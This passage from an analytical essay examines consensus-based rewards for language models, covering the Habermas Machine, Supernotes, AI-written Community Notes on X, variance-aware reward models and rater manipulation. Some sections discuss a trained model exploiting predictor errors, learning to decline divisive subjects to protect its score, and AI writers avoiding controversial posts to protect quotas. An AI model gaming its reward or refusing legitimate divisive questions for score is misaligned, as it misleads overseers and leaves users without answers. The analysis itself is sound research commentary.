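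On 41% of the questions where the group disagreed, at least one statement won everyone's support. A published example shows how this might happen. Asked whether to lower speed limits, two participants were broadly content with the current limits and a third wanted lower ones to cut pollution and deaths. The statement was that current limits are appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and drivers should learn how speed affects pollution. This kept the policy the majority preferred and only mentioned the third participant's concerns.

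Several of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). A fine-tuned Chinchilla writes many candidate statements, and a personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank them, instead of predicting scores. The system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose a statement. Members then criticise the winner in writing, and the system drafts and chooses again.

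The voting rule satisfies independence of clones, meaning that near-copies of a candidate can't change the result by splitting its vote. This is a sensible precaution because language models write a lot of near-copies, and the Borda count behind ordinary reward models doesn't provide it. But common voting rules with this property let a firm majority win, so a simulated election of this kind is a weaker test of consensus than requiring approval from every camp.

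The experiments had 5,734 British participants in total. In the main comparison, 75 groups of six each had one member act as mediator. These mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, but they received training and were promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. Because the experiment compared the complete system with human mediators, the 56% doesn't show how much the simulated election contributed.

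The criticism stage is more informative for RLCF. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. People may like whatever they have just worked on, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people and withheld the criticisms from one version of the machine. The version that received them still got better rankings. Written objections evidently contain something useful that ratings don't, which supports letting note raters explain themselves. As in the earlier system, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights, while the simulated election only chose among finished statements.

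The Supernotes system used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without changing its weights. De and colleagues prompted the model to write 100 candidate notes for each post, based on the notes people had already proposed. They removed candidates that were argumentative or speculative, had broken or new links, or ran over 280 characters. The simulated jury scored the rest, and the highest-scoring one became the Supernote.

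In the main test, 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They found the Supernote more helpful 75.2% of the time. When the team ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, so the gain wasn't limited to notes that one side preferred.

A smaller follow-up tested what the scoring stage added. Twenty people compared each Supernote with a random candidate from the same generator and chose the Supernote 61.5% of the time, against an expected 50% if scoring made no difference. Because the figure pools everyone's choices, it shows that the jury picked more popular notes, but not whether those notes had more agreement between left and right.

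### How accurate the simulated jury is

De and colleagues also tested their predictor on ratings it had not trained on. It scored 0.85 on AUC, and the next best method they tried scored 0.78. On this measure, guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. But a predictor can do well on AUC just by identifying raters who approve of nearly everything and notes that are terrible. For bridging, it has to predict how people of different viewpoints would split over the same note, and a single figure for all ratings doesn't measure that.

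How the program turns probabilities into ratings makes a large difference. Suppose every juror has a 60% chance of finding an answer helpful, 20% of finding it somewhat helpful and 20% of finding it unhelpful. If the program always takes the most likely verdict, the whole jury votes "helpful" and the average rating is 1 instead of 0.70. De and colleagues instead drew each verdict at random according to its probability, which cut the average error in the predicted intercept from 0.16 to 0.09.

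An error of 0.09 is still large, since real raters rated Supernotes only 0.08 higher than the best existing notes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a jury this accurate would rank two notes 0.08 apart correctly about 69% of the time. It would do better if its errors on two notes about the same post tend to go in the same direction, which seems likely.

The direct test gave a similar picture. De and colleagues had the jury pick the best note on each post and checked the choice against the real scores:

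| Proposed notes on the post | Jury picked the best one | Guessing would pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76% | 50% |
| Three | 73% | 33% |
| More than three | 49% | 25% at most |
| All posts | 70% | 36% |

The jury's accuracy dropped to 49%, but guessing also got harder, and the jury still did about twice as well as chance. Reinforcement learning usually compares several answers to one prompt, so the third row is probably the best guide to training. A reward that identifies the best answer about half the time can still improve a model, because small advantages add up over thousands of prompts. Mistakes the jury makes consistently are a problem because they add up too.

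The main Supernotes test may show such a mistake. The team used only posts where the jury scored the Supernote above 0.40, the usual threshold for Helpful status, but participants' ratings produced an average score of 0.32. Picking the highest of many imperfect predictions tends to favour predictions that are too high. The scoring formula may also explain the gap, because it pulls sparsely rated notes towards zero and each Supernote had only about five real ratings.

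The predictor also has very little information about each juror. In the DeepMind systems, it had each person's written opinion on the question at hand, which no developer could collect for every prompt an assistant receives. In Supernotes, it had only two numbers per rater, a viewpoint factor and a leniency. Raters with the same two numbers get identical predictions, so the jury would not reflect any views particular to the religious minority in the earlier example, even if thousands of its members were in the pool.

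### Predictions where people disagree

A consensus score matters most for answers that divide people, and reward models seem to be weakest on those answers. To examine this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected an unusually large number of ratings per answer in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended prompts with 15 answers each and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also collected 12,500 ratings comparing pairs of answers. They then checked how closely the scores of 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four models acting as judges followed the average human rating.

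The match was substantially weaker on the answers that raters disagreed about most. It was also weaker on answers of similar average quality, and both results held when the team selected the answers in other ways.

Some of this drop is a statistical effect that has little to do with the models. Suppose the answers' true average ratings and a model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the model's scores and the ratings is then 0.71. If we keep only answers whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the model's errors are the same size. Disputed answers probably have a narrower range of average ratings too, because an answer with an average near 1 or 5 can't have divided people much. The average of 25 conflicting ratings is also less certain than the average of 25 similar ones.

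The cause may not matter much for training. Several answers from one model to one prompt are usually of similar quality, and the reward has to rank them anyway. Jiang and colleagues also found that such answers are very alike. They sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. If eight answers differ only in wording, the differences in their predicted intercepts will be mostly error, and tuning will train the model on that error.

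The study doesn't test a simulated jury, though. The reward models it examined give each answer one score without any information about the rater, and the target was the overall average, which isn't what a consensus score measures. Most of the prompts asked for things like creative writing and ideas, and the researchers didn't choose them to divide people politically. Someone could test a simulated jury on public Community Notes data without collecting new ratings. They would take notes that split the raters, predict approval on each side, and compare the predictions with each side's actual ratings.

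### Predicting the spread as well as the average

One possible remedy is a reward model that estimates how much raters are likely to differ. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a weakness in the Bradley-Terry formula, which can only give two answers equal scores when raters split evenly between them. The formula therefore can't distinguish two answers that nobody feels strongly about from two that each delight half the raters and annoy the rest.

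A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. But comparisons alone don't determine these numbers. If two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the chance is 76%. If we double all four numbers, it is still 76%. In practice, Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian model trained on comparisons learned means and spreads that were strongly correlated, so the spread added little.

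Their solution is to label single answers as well, according to whether they pass a low and a high quality threshold (the "anchors"). If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores for the probabilities of passing thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

With the thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so its mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$ are both 1. If the chance of passing the first threshold is only 69%, $z_1$ is 0.5, which leaves the mean at 1 and raises the standard deviation to 2. A cautious developer could score each answer by its tenth percentile, $r - 1.28s$, which would give the first answer −0.28 and the more divisive one −1.56.

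Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared the same answers. With the anchors, accuracy on the standard RewardBench test rose from 71.7% to between 78% and 82% for one dataset, and from 79.4% to between 80% and 84% for another. Results on a second test, PPE-P, were mixed. After training on the first dataset, two versions with anchors scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley-Terry model.

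When the team used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, scoring by a low percentile worked better than scoring by a high one. That fits the earlier finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ranking answers by the bottom of their range let fewer harmful replies win. But the final grades came from another reward model rather than people, and that model gives a single score of the kind RLCF is meant to improve on. The anchor labels also came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's standard of quality.

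Two answers can also have the same spread of verdicts when only one of them divides the camps. Suppose camps A and B are the same size, and one answer has 70% approval in each while another has 100% in A and 40% in B. Both have 70% approval overall and the same variance in individual verdicts, so a variance-aware model gives no basis for choosing between them. The lowest-camp and product rules both score the first higher, which is why predictions by type of rater are still necessary. A developer could combine the two methods by predicting each camp's approval with a margin of error, then rewarding an answer only for the low end of that range. The model would then gain little from answers whose predicted approval is very uncertain.

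### From selecting to training

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a bridging score, though a company could easily have run one internally. X has tuned a note-writing model on note data, which the next section covers. The other evidence for the RLCF reward comes from systems that use predicted approval to choose among finished texts.

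Bakker and colleagues picked the best of several outputs instead of using reinforcement learning because work at the time suggested that this did as well or better, and it let them change the welfare function without retraining. However, it requires 16 drafts for every answer, or 100 in the case of Supernotes. It also shifts the model's answers less, since picking the best of 16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, which gives the model far more opportunity to exploit the predictor's mistakes. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer's predicted intercept is 0.5 higher than another's, training could multiply the odds of the first answer against the second by about 150.

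Experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that a model can be good at picking answers but still fail as a training reward. They compared a plain Bradley-Terry model, a model trained on majority verdicts and a Gaussian model without anchors. All three did about equally well at picking the best of several answers, but when used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the majority-verdict and Gaussian models soon began to make the tuned model worse. A simulated jury that chooses good notes from a list of 100 could also fail as a reward, and the Supernotes results can't rule that out.

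## What happened when AI-written notes met real raters

The Supernotes tests relied on a few dozen recruited participants. Since September 2025, volunteers on X have also rated AI-written notes. Outside developers can connect an AI writer to Community Notes, and its notes carry an AI label but go through the same rating process and algorithm as everyone else's.

AI writers soon produced a large share of the notes the public sees. Within months of the launch, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day. One of them, a bot with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, had written 1,143 notes by mid-November (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes (Indicator, *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community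 Notes*).

Raters with opposing views accept a lot of AI-written notes. But a bot can get many notes accepted by writing a great many, or by picking posts where any competent note would succeed. Training on a consensus score may also help, but these counts can't separate its effect from the other two.

### A trial on the same posts

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports a trial that at least partly controls for the choice of post. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT, who also co-wrote the RLCF proposal, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write one. Automatic checks rejected drafts that had broken links, were too long or had poor predicted quality. The researchers spent about a month refining the prompts and the pipeline but didn't train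 either model on ratings.

The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the two sets received a total of 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

Only 13.1% of the AI-written notes reached Helpful status, against 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI notes were at a disadvantage because they tended to appear later. X doesn't offer a post to AI writers until enough users have flagged it, whereas people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts that had both kinds of note, people wrote 66% of theirs before the AI note appeared. The median AI note therefore received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

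To remove this handicap, the researchers kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, then ran the Community Notes algorithm on those ratings. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is unlikely to be chance (adjusted $p=0.010$) but is small next to the 0.40 that a note needs for Helpful status. The method also discarded 87% of the ratings and left about eight per note. With so few ratings, hardly any notes could reach Helpful status, and the rates of 2.4% for AI and 1.9% for humans don't differ reliably.

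Two other checks kept more of the ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes had Helpful status. Among notes that appeared within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Raters rejected AI notes less often: among notes with at least 30 ratings, 0.6% of the AI notes had Not Helpful status, against 4.6% of the human notes. The AI writer seems to have written fewer bad notes rather than more good ones, which is roughly what one would expect when comparing a single careful writer with a crowd that includes some careless people. Its share of notes reaching Helpful status was higher than that of 78% of the human writers who had written at least 30 notes.

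The most direct comparison, in the appendix, uses 21,978 cases in which one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of cases, the person gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest, so about 16% of all cases favoured the AI note and about 13% favoured the human one. People who rate both notes may be unusually inclined to treat them alike, but the AI notes' advantage here is still much smaller than the paper's headline results suggest.

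### Left, right and centre

The main claim is that AI notes got better ratings from raters across the political spectrum, and may therefore be good at winning cross-partisan consensus. The researchers classed raters with a viewpoint factor below −0.15 as left-leaning, those above 0.15 as right-leaning, and those in between as neutral. They also fitted a model to the individual ratings, which were on the usual Community Notes scale from 0 to 1.

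| Raters | AI notes: average share rated helpful | Human notes: average share rated helpful | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

The simple percentages support the claim, although the gain on the right is only half as large. But they count a note with one rating as heavily as a note with hundreds. The model instead uses each rating and adjusts for how generous the rater usually is, and it shows almost no preference for the AI notes among right-leaning raters. Their estimated gain of 0.012 could well be zero, since the estimate for neutral raters has a standard error of 0.010.

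How much AI notes improve on human notes depends on the consensus rule. In the model, human notes average 0.754 among left-leaning raters and 0.726 among right-leaning ones, while AI notes average 0.849 and 0.738. With equal weight for each camp, the average rises from 0.740 to 0.794. Under the lowest-camp rule, the score rises only from 0.726 to 0.738. Both camps rate the AI notes higher, but the gap between the camps grows from about 0.03 to 0.11.

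A second version of the model treats viewpoint as a continuous line. In it the AI advantage is 0.104 at the centre and shrinks towards both ends, reaching zero at a factor of about −1.0 on the left but already at about +0.55 on the right. Beyond those points, the model predicts that raters would prefer the human notes. (Curves of this sort are least reliable at the ends, so the prediction for the most extreme raters deserves little weight.)

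The size of the advantage at the centre is also doubtful. Only 814 of the 1,597 posts had both kinds of note, and the main model compares notes across different posts. When the researchers allowed for differences between posts, the advantage at the centre fell from 0.104 to 0.066, and on the right it disappeared at about +0.38.

The AI writer's choice of sources is one possible reason for the lopsided gain. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, the BBC in 4.2% and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, while human writers cited them in 1.6%, 1.1% and 0.7% of theirs. Human writers linked to posts on X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI writer. If right-leaning raters trust established media less, they may have marked the AI notes down for their links rather than their wording. The researchers didn't test this, and another AI writer could easily be told to cite different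 sources.

Despite these limits, an AI writer with no training on ratings wrote notes that no broad group liked less than human ones. It did so on a live platform, on topics that included a polarised country's politics. Its notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and video. Still, "across the political spectrum" is a stronger claim than the model supports.

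### Choosing which posts to write about

A much larger comparison seems to favour AI. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers every note from September 2025 to late March 2026. Twenty-four active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, of which 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes.

A large part of the AI accounts' advantage in the R Street data, possibly all of it, could come from the posts they worked on. In the MIT trial, which took place during the same months, people did better than the AI. The trial covered posts that enough users had flagged and that an AI writer had judged worth a note, and 18.0% of human notes on those posts reached Helpful status. That is about twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as the AI accounts' overall rate. The doubling is not a coincidence,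 though the exact match is, since one of the figures comes from a small sample of posts.

The study's preferred measure is the "verdict success rate", the share of notes rated Helpful among those that received a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This measure avoids blaming a writer for notes that nobody rated, but it also leaves out notes that the algorithm held back because their support was too one-sided, which are the failures that matter most for a consensus score. If nine of a writer's 100 notes become Helpful, one becomes Not Helpful and 60 are held back because only one camp likes them, the writer's verdict success rate is still 90%.

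R Street Institute also estimates that 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would yield 6,193 more Helpful notes if enough people rated them. That assumes about 88% of them would reach Helpful status. In the MIT trial, 27.9% of the AI notes with at least 30 ratings had that status, and most of the others were still undecided. More ratings would make some of the 7,040 notes Helpful, but surely not 6,193 of them.

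The raters' stated reasons suggest that the AI writers were better at wording a correction than at judging whether one was needed. Raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, against 42.4% for human notes. One rejected AI note, for example, correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only making a joke. Raters complained less often about opinion, speculation or biased language in AI notes than in human notes.

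Developers can address this problem without training the model. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4, an off-the-shelf model from Anthropic. The bot was letting through too many mediocre notes, so Young added stricter filters, including one that checks whether the original post was rhetorical. According to the R Street study, the bot's performance improved.

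Any part of the gain in the field results that comes from choosing posts won't carry over to a chat assistant, which can't raise its success rate by skipping difficult ones.

### X's own writer

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the operator of Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They kept the system unchanged from 2 to 29 June 2026 so that they could measure it. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also makes the Grok models. They have published the system's code and prompts, and it receives posts through the same public interface as other AI writers.

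Indicator had described the people behind the bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but by June, at least, that description was wrong about the most important one.

The system works in stages:

1. A small neural network predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from anyone, using the post's text, its author's record and figures such as views and replies. The system drops posts with poor prospects, except in the feed with the most user requests.
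2. Two language models research each remaining post and draft up to three notes each. Either model can decline.
3. A scoring model picks the better drafts, and several "rejectors" then look for reasons not to submit them. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the sources against the images in the post.
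4. After submission, a further model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. It can act after three ratings if it is very confident, and it takes account of how many ratings came from each side and from the middle.

If a published note hasn't reached Helpful status after one hour or three, the system may also try a revised version. The filtering is severe, as the figures for the largest feed show:

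| Stage | Posts remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed the first prediction | 116,649 | 17% |
| Received a draft | 76,787 | 66% |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 | 12% |
| Received a Helpful note | 946 | 11% |

Only one post in about 720 ended up with a Helpful note from the system. The first stage also discarded nearly a quarter of the posts in the feed on which a human note reached Helpful status. The feed contained 73.4% of all such posts before that stage and 55.8% after it.

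Overall, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to reach Helpful status as notes from anyone else, and received about 40% as many ratings on average. Together, these differences gave it nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating, mostly because each note used fewer ratings. Deleting a note after a few bad ratings saves raters' time but doesn't improve the notes themselves.

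The figures also leave out Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Grok drafts a note when a user requests one, then revises it as ratings and suggestions arrive. The total share of notes with some AI writing is therefore higher.

Among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had a higher rate of Helpful notes than other AI writers, but the difference was only just significant ($p=0.037$). The others wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smallest feeds, where users had already identified the most promising posts, whereas the Community Writer kept up its success rate on much larger feeds with fewer good candidates. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the feeds or for running costs, and that they grouped all the other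 AI writers together.

People still wrote many of the Helpful notes. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 30% had no AI note, not even a deleted one, and 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI notes on that 42% and felt no need to write their own. That may often be true, but some of those posts might not have attracted a human note anyway.

### What the training added

One of the two writing models, CN Grok, is closer to RLCF than anything else in public use. SpaceXAI gave this version of Grok extra training on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation. The other model, Grok 4.20, did not get this training and uses a longer, more detailed prompt.

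It is unclear what the extra training consisted of. Miller and colleagues write only that it used inputs about what people had found helpful before, so that the model would write notes people find helpful. The model could have been shown successful notes to imitate, which would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or trained to prefer successful notes to failed ones. It could also have been trained by reinforcement learning with a predicted note intercept as the reward, as the RLCF proposal describes. The main text doesn't disclose a reward, and the two appendices cover the limits on how many notes an AI writer may submit and the number of ratings that notes receive.

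No comparison isolates the effect of the training, either. The 52% figure is for a system with two writers, several filters and a deletion model, and any of them could be responsible for its success. SpaceXAI also trained one of the filters, a model that predicts helpfulness, on Community Notes data. Like the simulated jury in Supernotes, this model chooses among finished texts. Its use shows that SpaceXAI considers predicted approval useful for selection, but doesn't show whether it works as a training reward.

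The company probably has data that would help. If drafts from both writers pass every filter, the system submits CN Grok's and, on a random 10% of posts, may also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing the ratings of those pairs would take almost no work, but the paper doesn't report the result. The test would be imperfect because the writers have different prompts as well as different training. And if training mainly helps CN Grok write fewer bad drafts, comparing only drafts that passed the filters would miss that benefit.

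A better experiment would start with two copies of one model and train only one of them on the ratings. Both would use the same prompt, and the developers would assign posts to them at random. Raters would see some unfiltered drafts from each, and the results would include approval in each camp. Outsiders can't easily do this because X forbids them to use its content to train a foundation or frontier model.

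The MIT trial makes the question more pressing. If an untrained model with a good prompt and simple checks can already match people on the same posts, training has to improve on that model's notes rather than on the average human note. It would have the most room to improve among right-leaning raters, who gained least from the untrained model.

### What the quota rewards

AI writers already face something like a consensus reward, though it acts on their developers rather than on the models' weights. X limits how many notes each writer may submit per day, and the limit depends on its "hit rate":

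$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{all notes}}$$

The calculation over the last 14 days ignores notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that writers don't suffer for working on obscure posts. Deleted notes still count towards the total. For an established writer, the main points on the scale are these:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day, at full quota |
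|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the net number of successful notes by 20, so developers have a good reason to filter out poor notes before raters see them. For notes with enough ratings or a verdict, human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

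Tying the quota to the hit rate also gives AI writers a reason to avoid subjects that divide people. For example, a writer with a 20% hit rate on uncontroversial posts would be allowed 500 notes a day. If it devoted half its notes to election rumours, where its hit rate was 2%, its average would drop to 11% and its quota to 80, so its net successes would fall from about 100 a day to nine.

Raters can find it difficult to agree on notes about election rumours. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that none of the some 50 notes written to correct the claim reached consensus.

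She has since built her own note-writing bot to answer election rumours. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check each other's work, and she approves each note before submission. Finding evidence is hard because many state and local government websites block automated access, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to report what an official has already published. Getting raters to agree is even harder. The bot's note on a viral false story about the politician James Talarico received five ratings. The most prominent posts about that story drew more than 100 competing notes, around 2% of which had reached Helpful status when she checked.

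The bot now also writes about health, because it needed more successful notes to protect its quota. Its notes on uncontroversial subjects, such as the causes of body odour, do well. Notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer get a hostile reception. This is one person's experience with an early version of a bot, but it fits the incentive that the quota creates to choose uncontroversial subjects.

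Wider counts are mixed. In the R Street data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones, so some AI writers do write successful notes on politics (though the choice of posts probably helps here too). But a NewsGuard study reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterm elections, even though AI writers were by then producing notes on a huge scale.

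Like the developers, a model trained on Helpful status could learn to favor easier subjects. Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt would reduce this incentive, since the model couldn't gain by switching subjects. But if the model may also decline to answer, and a divisive answer scores lower than declining, it will learn to decline on the subjects where people disagree most.

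## Preventing gaming by raters and by the model

Raters can push a score up or down by voting against their own judgement. A model can also raise its score without getting better, by finding answers that honest raters approve of for the wrong reasons. These problems need separate remedies, because even honest raters may believe a persuasive but false answer.

### Blocking is easier than promoting

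Bridging makes it hard to promote a partisan text. Suppose ten people from each camp have rated an answer, and two in camp B approve. To lift its approval in B from 20% to 70%, its supporters need 17 more approving votes from accounts that the algorithm places in B. Each of those accounts first needs a record of voting like B's members, so its owner has to approve many texts he dislikes.

Raters can block a good text without disguising which camp they belong to. In the earlier examples, seven of the ten raters in each camp approve of answer Y. If five more raters join camp B and vote against it, whatever they really think, its approval in B drops from 70% to 47%. Its lowest-camp score falls from 0.70 to 0.47 and its product from 0.49 to 0.33.

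Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how many such voters the system could withstand. They ran X's published code on simulated data in which 10,750 raters gave 20,000 notes about 1.84 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as they are on X. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

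Even with honest, unpolarised raters, 30–40% of the notes that deserved publication stayed hidden. Sparse data probably explains most of this, because the figure was 1.3% in a smaller test where all 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes. The team then added saboteurs, who rated normally except that they swapped "helpful" and "not helpful" whenever a note deserved publication. Once saboteurs made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only a few notes, none of which deserved publication, even though the saboteurs did not coordinate.

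The collapse is sudden because of the filter that drops raters who disagree with the outcome too often. The filter works well while saboteurs make up less than about 10% of raters. At around 12%, their votes change the outcomes, so they no longer disagree with them often enough for the filter to remove them.

Saboteurs who target only notes with a particular slant must make up a larger share of raters. When they were about 20% of raters, they suppressed every deserving note on the targeted side. The share of that side's notes that were published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the other side's notes did slightly better than before. If the honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, saboteurs making up as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

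These thresholds are rough. The simulated saboteurs always recognised a good note, which real ones wouldn't, and the simulation published about 20% of notes, while X publishes about 8%. Ratings on X are also so concentrated that a group of busy accounts much smaller than 12% of its 1.3 million raters (156,000 people) could supply 12% of the ratings. The share of ratings is therefore probably a better guide to the danger than the share of raters.

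### Five accounts in a British election

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes an apparent real case of gaming. During the 2024 British general election, five accounts worked together to try to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted lost Helpful status.

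Five accounts can be a significant share of the raters on one note, even though they are a negligible share of all raters. In the MIT trial of AI-written notes, the median human note had 51 ratings. Five additional hostile votes would be 9% of the total, and about twice that share within one camp. A note only slightly above the threshold could easily lose its status.

The case is good evidence that people will try to remove notes this way, but weaker evidence about how well it works. It is unclear how many notes these five accounts removed, because a party leader's posts during an election attract many hostile raters who act independently, and some of the notes would have lost their status anyway. Indicator also found that the group's arguments weren't always wrong, and could not establish who was behind the group.

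An attack on training data would last longer than an attack on a note. Suppose a fifth of camp B's ratings on some subject come from people who reject every accurate text. Y's approval in B then falls from 70% to 56%, and a reward model trained on these ratings will predict 56% for similar answers to every later prompt on that subject, until someone collects new ratings.

### Raters who exaggerate

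Raters who have no wish to sabotage the model may still vote strategically. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) gives an example with two raters and two answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each rater. The second is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. If both are honest, the first answer wins with an average of 0.5 against 0.375. But if rater 1 claims that the first answer is worth nothing to her, its average drops to 0.25 and the second answer wins. She gains 0.25 by lying, and rater 2 loses 0.5.

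The lowest-rater rule doesn't prevent this. Rater 1's claim leaves both answers with a minimum of zero, and if she instead claims that the first answer harms her, the second wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the rule in MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated in this way. A scale that stops at "not helpful" limits how far she can exaggerate, but she still has a reason to give the lowest mark to an answer she quite likes.

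A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying, whatever the others do. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method delivers at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. For a panel of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, that would be 2.5%. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, both of which are very poor ways to train a chatbot.

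The team compromises by using a median. If five people give marks of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the median is 6, and the person who gave 9 can't raise it by giving 100. The team estimates each rater's reward separately, takes the median of every parameter, and assumes the worst case within the margin of error. Under extra assumptions about which policies are possible, raters gain less from lying as each supplies more data, and the result approaches the best average as both raters and data increase.

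A plain median can favor the larger camp, though, which is a drawback for bridging. In a pool with 70 raters from A and 30 from B, the middle rater will usually belong to A, so the median verdict on answer X is "helpful" when 95% of A but only 20% of B approve it. Developers could take a median within each camp and then combine the camps, but the proofs don't cover that method. The proofs also cover only raters who lie individually, not groups who agree on how to vote.

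Gaming by raters is a bigger concern with volunteers who join because they care about politics than with paid contractors, who have little reason to care which answer wins.

### Defences against dishonest raters

| Defence | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks: X requires a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations | No published test of how many attacks they stop | Keeps out some honest newcomers; doesn't stop real people from coordinating |
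| Dropping raters who often disagree with the outcome | Worked in simulation below about 10% saboteurs, failed near 12% | Also removes sincere dissenters |
| Capping each account's influence | Nudo and colleagues suggest it, but they tested removing busy raters, not capping them | Discards ratings that the system needs; does little against many accounts acting together |
| Comparing volunteers with randomly chosen raters | X uses it; no published success rate | Small samples miss modest manipulation |
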